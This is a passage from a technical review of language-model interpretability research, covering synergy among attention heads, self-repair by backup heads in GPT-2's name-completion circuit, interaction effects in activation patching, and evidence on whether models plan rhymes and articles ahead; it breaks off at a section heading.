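These effect sizes are values of Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among individual runs. A value of 5.0 means that the groups hardly overlapped, but if the runs in each group were very similar, the averages could still differ by only a few percentage points. With five runs per group, the effect of 1.4 in the comparison with random heads has a standard error of about 0.7, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 3.

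Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that supervised training mainly makes a model memorise, which any head can do, while reinforcement learning makes it generalise, which requires synergy. They didn't test this directly. The two kinds of training also used different datasets, which may have contributed to the difference.

The evidence about layers is mixed here too. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed the middle layers of the closely related Qwen2.5-1.5B most and left the early and late layers comparatively stable. Training the synergistic heads might therefore help only because it allows changes in the layers that reinforcement learning would change most anyway. But *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) found that the training signal in reinforcement learning was spread almost evenly across layers, with the top 30% receiving only 35.7%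 of it. It cites an earlier result for supervised training in which the top 30% received more than 80%. These figures suggest that the choice of layers should matter more in supervised training, but the opposite happened. Training a random half of the heads with the same number from each layer would show whether layer explains the result.

### Negative results for groups of three

A study of triples appears to contradict the idea of a synergistic core. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, treats heads as players in a game, each trying to minimise a quantity called free energy. The theory is elaborate, but its simplifying assumptions reduce the value of a group of heads to the joint entropy H of their outputs. Möbius inversion of those entropies, with the sign chosen so that positive values mean synergy, gives for three heads

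Δ(1,2,3) = H₁₂ + H₁₃ + H₂₃ − H₁ − H₂ − H₃ − H₁₂₃

where H₁₂ is the joint entropy of heads 1 and 2, and so on. This is the O-information of three variables with its sign reversed.

Bouchaffra calculated the entropies over 500 school mathematics problems, reducing each head's output to the positions that received the most attention. Every triple of heads had a negative value in all three models (BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama). The analysis covered only the first layer of BERT and GPT-2. Bouchaffra concludes that groups of three heads are redundant.

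A simpler explanation may be that each head's output was different for every problem in the sample. Almost every pair of BERT heads had a shared information of 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500. That is the highest entropy a sample of 500 can have, measured with natural logarithms, and it occurs when all 500 outputs are different. A record of which positions a head attended to throughout a long problem would hardly ever repeat, so each head's output would identify the problem and therefore the output of every other head. In a sample of 500 people, fingerprints and phone numbers would also appear to share 6.215 units of information, because each identifies the person.

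If all seven entropies in the formula are 6.215, the result is −6.215, whatever the heads do. The GPT-2 figures fit this explanation. Bouchaffra reports −5.403 for the first three heads and notes that one of them has a lower entropy than the others. If that head's entropy were 5.403 and the other six terms were at the maximum of 6.215, the result would be exactly −5.403. Any pair that includes that head would also share 5.403, matching the study's lowest pair values of about 5.4. The negative triples therefore probably reflect the sample size, and they would appear even if the heads were synergistic.

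Better estimates from the first layer would be compatible with a synergistic core, since Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found mostly redundancy in early layers. First-layer heads read the tokens before any other layer has processed them, and heads in the same layer can't use one another's outputs. The positions these heads attend to also don't capture the content they copy.

Bouchaffra also used the entropies of single heads and pairs to decide which heads to remove from GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing a random 20% raised it to about 38. But when most entropies are at the maximum, the lowest-scoring heads are mainly those that attend to the same positions in many problems. The result suggests that such heads are less useful, but it doesn't show that interactions among three heads are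 negligible.

### When does joint information count as emergence?

Researchers use "synergy" for interactions between heads, for circuits that extend across layers and for groups of AI agents that do better than one agent. Riedl and Rosas argue that these claims can't be compared, or even properly disputed, without a common standard, so they propose the minimum requirement mentioned earlier, which is synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. Emergence in this sense differs from the "emergent abilities" that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which can depend on how researchers score the answers.

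The synergistic-core study doesn't quite meet this standard. It measures the information that heads carry about their own later activity, not about whether the answer is right or the story stays consistent. The removal and training experiments connect the heads to performance, but they don't show that the synergistic information itself improves performance.

Riedl and Rosas describe three tests. The simplest takes two components at a time and calculates their synergistic information about their joint future state, usually reporting the median over all pairs. The researcher does not have to specify a property of the whole system. The test can miss any effect that needs three or more components, and when redundancy is measured by minimum mutual information, it gives a positive result for two unconnected components that each predict only themselves.

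A stricter test is whether a property V of the whole system, such as the parity of many components, provides information about the system's future that no individual component provides. Because all the components together determine V, it has to be compared with single components, or with groups up to a chosen size. Riedl and Rosas consider this the most rigorous test, but it requires the joint statistics of all the components, which nobody could estimate for hundreds of heads.

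The practical alternative compares how well V predicts its own future with how well each component does:

Ψ = I( V(t) ; V(t+ℓ) ) − Σ I( Xₖ(t) ; V(t+ℓ) )

where ℓ is the delay and the sum runs over all components. A positive value counts as a sign of emergence. A negative one is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every component that carries it. If V provides 1 bit about its own future and ten heads all carry the same 0.2 bits of it, Ψ is 1 − 2 = −1, although the heads account for only 0.2 bits and the other 0.8 could be synergistic.

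A positive Ψ doesn't establish an interaction either. Suppose ten unconnected components vary independently with bell-shaped distributions, each has a correlation of 0.9 with its own next value, and V is their sum. V then provides about 1.2 bits about V's next value, while each component provides about 0.06 bits, or 0.6 in total. Ψ is the difference, about +0.6, although the system only adds, as the residual stream does.

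Riedl applied the first and third tests to groups of ten language-model agents that had to propose numbers adding up to a hidden target. The agents were told only whether their total was too high or too low. V was the group's error, a real task outcome, and both tests were positive. Synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on attention heads, where V could be whether a model keeps a character's name consistent, for example.

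Riedl and Rosas also propose ways to test whether synergy matters for ability. They predict that models are less accurate on tasks that require more joint information, even when people find the tasks equally difficult. Their example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance alone favours walking, and one has to combine it with the purpose of the trip to realise that the car has to come too. They also predict that models trained to reason in writing have less synergy within each forward pass, because the text stores the intermediate results.

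## What is missed when components are removed one at a time?

The tests of synergistic heads did not compare the damage from removing a group of heads with the damage from removing each head alone. Researchers have made this comparison in GPT-2 small, on a small task called indirect object identification. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the correct next word is "Mary". The model's margin is its score for the correct name minus its score for the other name, averaged over many prompts with different names and places.

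Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the attention heads behind this behaviour in 2023. Several early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where name-mover heads use it to attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. Three primary name movers do most of the copying. By removing heads in groups, Wang and colleagues also found eight backup heads that gained influence once the primary name movers were gone.

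### Self-repair in the name-completion circuit

Gong and colleagues removed these heads by setting their outputs to zero. The intact model had a margin of 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the single losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, whereas the losses for random sets of the same size were roughly additive. If we treat the primary heads as one component and the backups as another, their interaction coefficient is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, which is more than the two groups' separate losses combined. A positive coefficient under removal indicates an OR relation, in which either group alone is enough.

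This is self-repair, in which other components take over a removed component's work. In the intact model, the primary heads directly add about 2.52 to the margin and the backups add 0.57, while the other 133 heads subtract 0.77. Without the primary heads, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39, so the backups make up for about 1.11 of the lost 2.52 and the other heads make up for about 1.16. The usual account, in which the backups take over, explains only about half of the repair.

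Part of the repair comes from rescaling. The model rescales the residual stream by its overall size before using it, so when a large contribution is removed, the remaining ones count for more. Gong and colleagues tested this by keeping the scaling factor at its original value. The backups' influence still grew about 80% as much as it did when the factor could change, so rescaling explains only a small part of the growth.

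They also removed the primary heads while holding the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response had been offsetting part of the loss. The response is gradual, with the backups' outputs growing by about 4% when the researchers reduced the primary heads to 75% of their strength and by 15% when they removed them entirely. Even with all eleven heads removed, the model answered correctly on 71% of prompts, so it does not rely on these heads alone to find the right name.

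### When a backup looks like an irrelevant head

Removing one head at a time can miss a backup completely. Suppose the output is

q + (1 − q) · b

where q is 1 if the primary heads are present and 0 if they are not, and b is the activity of a backup. A third head, n, has no effect on the output at all. In the intact model, q, b and n are all 1. The output is then 1 whatever happens to b or n, so removing either one changes nothing, and so does a slight change in the activity of either. After the primary heads are removed, the output equals b, while n still has no effect.

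Gong and colleagues used an example of this form to prove that some backup heads cannot be distinguished from irrelevant ones by each head's activity, its local influence on the output and the effect of removing it from the intact model. More data of the same kind would not help. This supports the erasure claim, but only for methods that score heads separately in an intact model.

The proposed remedy, conditional co-ablation, applies the before-and-after comparison described earlier, with the primary heads as the chosen set. It then ranks the other heads by how much their effect has grown. The size of an effect is the overall change in the scores of all possible next words, with likely words counting more. Comparing the 141 non-primary heads takes 283 runs through the prompts.

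The researchers scored the ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard attribution method on the intact model. Measuring effects only after removing the primary heads, without subtracting the earlier effects, scored 0.758. The researchers then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that resembled the primary set in depth and damage caused. Removing 16 such sets gave an average score of about 0.40, so the method's ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does.

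High-order interactions contribute little to identifying the backups in this circuit. The growth in a head's effect combines its interactions with one, two or all three primary heads, but a version that used only pairwise (second-order) interactions still scored 0.927.

The proof covers only measurements of single heads, and the intact model contains more information than these capture. Ranking heads by how closely the lengths of their outputs track those of the primary heads scored 0.93. Real backups are also not fully dormant, since removing all eight from the intact model harms performance about as much as removing the three primary heads.

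Despite its high ranking score, the method included only four of the eight known backup heads in its top eight. When the researchers removed its top eight along with the primary heads, the margin differed by an average of 0.99 from the margin after removing the known backups, compared with 1.24 for random heads. This is a modest improvement over random heads, though the list of known backups may be incomplete.

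The evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested eight of them on sequences that repeat. They removed four heads that help continue the repetition, then ten more chosen by the method being tested. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models. On average it did 6.7 times as much, but one of the standard attribution methods averaged 6.9 times. So the large advantage in GPT-2 small may depend on that circuit's unusually quiet backups.

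### The interaction inside a single patching score

Activation patching replaces an attention head's activity with its activity on another prompt. Researchers often treat the resulting change in output as that head's own contribution. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) showed that the change also includes an interaction between the head and the rest of the model.

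Let Y(head, rest) be the margin, with 1 for activity from the normal prompt and 0 for activity from an altered prompt. "Rest" means everything that reaches the output by routes around the head. There are two ways to test the head. A researcher can start with the normal prompt and corrupt the head, which lowers the margin by

Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)

or start with the altered prompt and restore the head, which raises the margin by

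Y(1,0) − Y(0,0).

The corruption effect minus the restoration effect is

Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) − Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)

which is exactly the interaction coefficient that Möbius inversion gives for inserting two components, the head and the rest. If the model only added their contributions, the two tests would agree. A negative value indicates an OR relation and a positive value an AND relation, although other relations can produce the same signs.

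The most important name mover in GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9, has a much larger effect when restored alone than when corrupted alone. Restoring it raises the margin by 2.575, the most of any head, while corrupting it lowers the margin by only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. The interaction is −2.281, so the standard test misses nearly all of the head's potential contribution because the rest of the model can make up for its loss.

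The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Restoring one of them barely changes the margin, because the altered prompt has no repeated name and the other heads lack the input they need. Corrupting one does lower the margin. All nine rank in the top 26 when researchers corrupt heads one at a time, but only one does when they restore heads one at a time. So neither test gives a complete list of the heads that matter.

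The size of the interaction also depends on the prompts. It is the product of how far the head's output moves between the two prompts, how far the rest moves, and how sharply the model's response curves between them. If the prompts are very similar, the interaction is nearly zero, so a study that uses such prompts can make interactions seem negligible. For a grammar task where the altered prompt changes one word from singular to plural, the two tests ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For name completion, the correlation was 0.919 when the altered prompt only swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used unrelated names with no repetition. In the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

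Artificial test models can mislead in the same way. Researchers often check their methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, because the right answer is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction between components in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method can do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

As with ablation, the effect of patching several heads together includes their interactions, which can be large. Corrupting the 26 heads of the name-completion circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than corrupting the circuit alone, so the interaction between the two sets was −2.52. The other heads help the model choose the correct name while the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is corrupted.

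The effect of an individual head can also reverse. One head in layer 10 normally lowers the right name's margin, and corrupting it raises the margin by 1.25. After the researchers corrupted the name movers, the same head raised the margin slightly, by 0.27. Changes like this probably account for much of the repair that Gong and colleagues measured outside the eight backups.

The backups also differ from one another. Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight behave much like name movers. Three of those four have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working, so they do not compensate when the name movers fail. Another backup, head 2 in layer 10, does compensate, and its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced activity instead of setting it to zero, which may partly explain why their results differ from Gong and colleagues' account of eight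 heads responding together.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The two patching tests miss different heads, so using both can show how components combine. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide the connections in a circuit into AND, OR and ADDER gates, where an ADDER gate sums its inputs. They build each gate from two attention heads and a threshold. Both heads output 1 in the AND and OR gates, while in the ADDER gate one outputs 1 and the other 1.5.

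| Gate | Rule for the summed input x | Both heads | One head | Neither |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AND | x − 1, or 0 if negative | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | x, but at most 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | x | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Removing one of two active heads changes the output of the AND and ADDER gates but not the OR gate. Restoring one head when both are missing changes the output of the OR and ADDER gates but not the AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore search for a circuit both by removal and by restoration. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the removal search, OR if it appears only in the restoration search, and ADDER if it appears in both.

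This also explains why repeated circuit searches can find different circuits. Some methods remove connections one after another and leave out each one that seems unimportant. At an OR gate, these methods discard the first input they test because it seems unnecessary, which makes the second essential, so the order of testing determines which input they keep. A method that restores the model before each new test misses both inputs.

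In the name-completion circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several heads that detect the repeated name. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For example, name movers needed input from both S-inhibition heads and induction heads, which track what followed an earlier occurrence of a word. ADDER gates made the largest contribution to the output in all three tasks studied. This counts against the idea that interactions account for most of the behaviour, at least in these tasks.

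The labels are only approximate. They depend on how many connections each search keeps, and when one search kept many more than the other, the scheme mislabelled ADDER connections as AND or OR. The proportions also vary with the search method. One method found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds, while another found mostly ADDER connections. The scheme also has no gate for XOR, where a second input reverses the effect of the first, so it can't measure how common such relations are.

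### Ranking heads in sets

Testing all possible sets of heads is impossible even in GPT-2 small. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that learns which sets are worth testing. It starts from a standard puzzle about causes, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, her throw does make a difference, because without it the bottle would not break.

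The equivalent for a language model is to corrupt some heads while holding later heads at their normal values, so that the later heads can't compensate. In GPT-2 small, corrupting the name movers as a group lowered the margin by 0.14, while corrupting the backups lowered it by 0.74, which makes the backups look more important. With other heads held fixed, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

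The learning program, JuntaLearner, gives every head an adjustable number that controls how likely it is to be chosen. At each step it draws several sets of heads, corrupts each set and measures the loss, optionally holding some later heads fixed. It then adjusts the numbers so that sets whose corruption does more damage become more likely to be drawn. It starts with large sets, where a head and its backup can be corrupted together, then uses smaller ones to separate the heads that matter from those that were merely drawn with them.

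Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with other methods on five tasks in each of three models. They scored how much corrupting the top-ranked heads damaged performance on the task, how well those heads could do the task when the rest were corrupted, and how little corrupting them harmed other tasks. JuntaLearner, with one setting per model, averaged 0.65, 0.59 and 0.48, and ordinary patching of one head at a time averaged 0.64, 0.59 and 0.47. They also report higher scores for settings chosen separately for each task and measure, but choosing the best of many settings tends to inflate the result.

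Interactions can badly distort the score of a particular head, but across these tasks, correcting for them hardly improved the overall ranking. JuntaLearner did better when it started with large sets than when it was trained on single heads. But holding all the eligible later heads fixed worsened all three measures in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, although it had corrected the ranking of the name movers. The clearest practical gain was speed. On Llama-3.1-8B's slowest task, JuntaLearner took about 15 minutes and exact patching took 97.

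Butler and colleagues found a larger benefit from including interactions when they applied ProxySPEX, their method based on decision trees, to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the model on multiple-choice questions about American history while setting random subsets of heads to zero in three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32). They fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from which heads remain, then used it to decide which heads to keep. In each group, the pruned model answered more test questions correctly than one pruned with a purely additive formula, and more than the best of 5,000 random choices.

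Interactions accounted for a larger share of the fitted formula in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer can't use one another's outputs, so these interactions must arise later, but very little computation remains after layers 30–32 of a 32-layer model. Some of the interactions may come from measuring accuracy. If either of two heads is enough to put the right answer ahead of the others, accuracy falls only when both are removed, even if the model simply adds their contributions. Measuring the difference in score between the right and wrong answers instead would show how much of the effect remains.

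### Three-way removals in a model of cells

The most direct search for third-order effects of removing features comes from biology. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer with an architecture similar to a language model's but trained on gene activity in single cells. The study used a sparse autoencoder to find features and tested eight groups of three, mostly from the same biological pathway. For each group, it removed each feature alone, each pair and all three together, and measured the effects on features in a later layer.

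Among 5,000 cases with a noticeable effect, removing all three features had a more-than-additive effect in 7 (0.14%) and a less-than-additive effect in 4,703 (94.1%). The effect was additive in the other 290. The joint effect averaged 74% of the sum of the single effects for pairs and 59% for groups of three. Kendiukhov concludes that the features are redundant and that the model has no high-order logical gates that need several of them at once.

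This conclusion does not follow, as the sign table for removal shows. Removing components in an AND relation has a less-than-additive effect, as removing these features does. Removing components that back each other up has a more-than-additive effect, which Kendiukhov almost never found.

Suppose a later feature has the value ab + ac + bc, where a, b and c are earlier features that all equal 1. Removing one feature lowers the value from 3 to 1, and removing two or three lowers it to 0. The joint effect is therefore 3/4 (75%) of the summed single effects for a pair and 3/6 (50%) for all three. These shares are close to the measured 74% and 59%, even though every term in the example is an AND relation, which needs both of its features.

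Comparing the joint effect with the single effects also doesn't isolate the third-order interaction, because interactions between pairs contribute to the joint effect too. If every feature has a single effect of 1, the reported averages imply about 1.48 for a pair and 1.77 for all three. The third-order coefficient is then 1.77 − 3 × 1.48 + 3, or about 0.33. This rough calculation from averages gives no reason to think that third-order interactions are absent. But a simple threshold below which the output can't fall could produce the same numbers, so they don't show that the features form a useful logical gate. Restoring the features one, two and three at a time would help distinguish backups from features that are needed together.

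### Spare capacity or necessary cooperation?

Backup behaviour shows that interactions exist in a language model, but it is poor evidence that normal behaviour depends on them. In an OR relation, one route is enough, whereas the dependence claim requires routes that fail unless they work together. In Gong and colleagues' freezing experiment, holding the backups at their normal outputs causes a drop of 0.57 once the primary heads are removed. Doing the same in the intact model would change nothing on the same prompt, because the backups already have those outputs. The response that produces self-repair is therefore unnecessary for the intact model's answer.

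The backup heads may still be more than spare capacity. In ordinary use, with no heads removed, the primary heads may respond more weakly to some prompts than to others. Since the backups' response grows gradually, it might keep answers stable across such prompts. Measuring this would require freezing the backups' response across varied text without removing anything.

The same circuit does contain cooperation that normal behaviour needs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports negative interactions under removal for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that supplies it with information. We would expect this if the heads form a chain in which each stage needs the one before. But removing heads one at a time reveals the members of such a chain, because losing any of them does damage. It is much worse at revealing backups, which the intact model can mostly do without.

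However, backups can hide an output's joint dependence on several heads. Suppose an output needs at least one of heads a₁ and a₂ and at least one of heads b₁ and b₂. Removing any single head has no effect, even though the output always needs an a and a b together. Of the six possible pairs, only removing a₁ with a₂ or b₁ with b₂ damages the output. Chen and colleagues found a similar structure in the name-completion circuit, where interchangeable heads feed into stages that need different kinds of information. Tests of single heads could therefore underestimate how much a behaviour depends on heads acting together, but removing and restoring whole groups of similar heads would reveal this dependence.

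## Do language models plan ahead, and which parts carry the plan?

In the name-completion task, the answer is already in the prompt, but to plan, a model has to select a word before reaching it and choose earlier words that lead up to it. If many components had to work together to build or hold a plan, that would be good evidence for the dependence claim. Researchers have mostly looked for plans in rhyming couplets, where the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first.

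### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning, which is planning inside a model that does not appear in its text. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later than the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word.

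Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This would be forward planning. Backward planning would also require the representation to cause the model to write "is", which is unlikely, since "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

Many earlier studies relied on probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Even if a probe can predict a word that the model writes much later, the model may not have planned it. For example, a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which takes no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

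*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) trained a probe on activations from the point where a model chooses between "a" and "an". In late layers, the probe's top five guesses for the word after the article included the actual word up to about 90% of the time, far more often than for other kinds of words. We would expect this if the coming noun determines the article, but the probe alone can't show that it does.

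Some behaviour that looks planned may also be possible without a plan. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) asked a model for sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, almost every sentence had exactly the right length. The study traces this ability to "countdown" heads. A model could use a running count of the words left to finish at the right length without representing any of the words in between.

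### Preparation or by-product?

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two reasons why a model's activations can contain information about later words. The first is pre-caching, in which the model computes something to help predict a later word, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. The second is breadcrumbs, in which what the model computes to predict the next word also happens to help it predict later ones.

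Training can produce pre-caching because an error at one word also adjusts the computations at earlier words that attention drew on. Wu and colleagues blocked this signal in what they call myopic training, so that the computation at each position learned only from its own next-word prediction. A myopic model can still use information from earlier positions, but training doesn't adjust the computations there to help later predictions.

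The first experiment used an artificial task in which the answer was sometimes the current number and sometimes a sum of the sines of multiples of the previous ten numbers. An ordinary two-layer transformer computed each sine when the number arrived and stored it until needed. Its loss stayed below 0.1, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. The myopic versions had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, so transformers can learn to prepare when a task requires it.

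On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2-sized model had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier words had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore got most of the benefit of context without being trained to prepare for later words. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in the Pythia models, which went up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the GPT-2 result may not hold for much larger models.

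In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a larger gap between tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 after normal training and 3.29 after myopic training. The models learned parts of speech and grammatical relations almost equally well either way, but pre-caching contributed to a feature that tracks how far into the story a word is. They conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching.

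This would matter a good deal for coherence, but they measured loss, not coherence. Blocking the signal also prevents a model from learning some useful circuits in which one attention layer prepares information for another, whether or not those circuits involve planning. Their version of myopic training also seems to have gone further than Wu and colleagues' by blocking the signal to the weights that determine what attention heads copy from earlier words, which may explain part of the larger gap.

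Rofin and colleagues also examined Gemma 2 2B, a trained language model. They removed features one at a time and compared the effect on predictions of later tokens with the effect on the prediction of the next token. Features with unusually large effects on later predictions were often related to code. But these features were less useful than others to a probe that predicted words up to five tokens ahead. This favours breadcrumbs as the explanation for much of what probes find.

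### How far ahead, and how many alternatives?

How far models look ahead seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and compressed their activations into a limited set of codes. They measured how much information the code for a prompt shared with the codes for the model's later choices. In text from an artificial grammar, the shared information dropped to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens.

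It stayed high in a path-finding task, where the model read a list of connections between numbered points and had to write a route from point 1 to point 2. On short routes, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

Each map had two correct routes and a decoy. When a model trained on ordinary next-token prediction gave one correct route, the prompt's code shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct route as with the decoy. On longer routes, the ratio dropped to 1.45. So the models kept some information about routes they didn't take, but they may not have considered those routes. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that activations could reveal an unused path because they represent the map, because the model worked out where the path leads, or because the decoding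 method reconstructed it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't change any activations, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The best-known causal evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced how it produced this line using an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raise or lower the activity of which others on one prompt. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

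When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line on "habit" instead, and the words before it changed to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also activated features for an unrelated word, such as "green", in 25 randomly sampled poems. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases, often after a new sentence that led up to it. In the carrot poem, this method changed the final word only when the researchers applied it at the line break.

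These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. They also suggest that the plan is easy to isolate, since changing a few features at one position changed the whole line. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) objects that outsiders can't reproduce the evidence, which consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model.

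### Planning for "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen instead tested five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a model's feed-forward layers using sparse features. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Choosing "an" requires some information about the noun that follows.

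The two smallest models always chose "a", which is more common in English than "an". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The smaller models' mistakes didn't always come from failing to work out the answer. In a similar task with "is" and "are", they could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

Features for the planned noun were active before the article. When Hanna and Ameisen set these features to zero, the correct "an" became less likely. In cases where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five sharply raised the probability of "an", but multiplying random features by five did not. Neither change made much difference where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default.

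The noun features work largely through other features, such as ones that promote "a" or "an", rather than by raising the score for "an" directly. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the changes with the model's other features frozen, the effects were much weaker, and strengthening the noun features now hurt as often as it helped.

This shows that the plan passes through several steps, but not that several features have to combine. Suppose the "accountant" feature switches on an "an" feature, which adds 6 to the score for "an". Removing either feature, or both, lowers that score by 6, so their interaction coefficient is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6. A chain can therefore produce a large interaction between its stages even if each stage only multiplies its input by a constant.

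The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters seem to have an early form of the same mechanism. When they failed to choose "an", far fewer features for the noun were active than when they succeeded.

### Couplets in open models

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. They gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, and the largest model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. The larger models usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy features for its rhyme.

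These features are simpler than whole rhymes. For a word like "stayed", Qwen-3 has separate features for the vowel and for the final "d". A rhyming word has to match both, and adding the two features' effects can be enough to favor such words. Suppose each feature adds 3 to the scores of all words with its sound. "Laid" then gains 6, while "lake" and "bed" gain 3 each. If their scores were otherwise equal, "laid" would be about 20 times as likely as either of them, even though the two features don't interact in their effect on the scores.

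To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those from another couplet. The largest model showed forward planning by ending its line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or about 60% if matching vowels were enough. To test for backward planning, in which earlier words prepare for the rhyme, they removed the last word from the lines written with and without this change and asked the model to complete both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the words written with the change had prepared for that rhyme no better than the words written without it.

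The researchers did find some planning over short distances. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models activated a feature for a particular word a few tokens early, such as "night" before "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in the middle of a children's story, the models sometimes wrote an entire phrase that led up to the word.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and think planning is far more common. Their steering method doesn't need sparse features. They averaged a model's activations over many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme and added 1.5 times the difference to the residual stream at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models. In a separate test with questions, steering towards a different noun also changed how often the models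 wrote "a" or "an" before it.

One test for backward planning removed the first line of a couplet, which had set the rhyme, and the last word of the second line. The model was then asked for a new last word, and it chose the original rhyme more often than chance. When the second line had been written while the model was steered toward a different rhyme, the model chose that rhyme about as reliably.

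These findings conflict less with Hanna and Ameisen's than they first appear to. One of the steered lines ended "bathed in a golden light", and a reader could guess "light" from "bathed in a golden" without seeing the first line. The line would count as backward planning in Maar and colleagues' test even if the rest of it had nothing to do with the rhyme. Their steering vectors may also contain information other than sound, such as subjects that often go with a particular set of rhyming words. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the rhyme features they could identify, and they acknowledge that their search missed some.

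Other studies of open models have found no plan for the rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports no evidence of planning when Gemma-2-2B completed a couplet with "habit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested several open models at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku had chosen its rhyme, and found that nothing there affected the rhyme. When the researchers activated a word's features at that point, the word sometimes appeared in the new line, but in 1,540 of those 1,545 lines it was the first word. However, they looked for features that directly promote a rhyme word, so they could have missed a plan stored in another form.

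### One model that moves the rhyme

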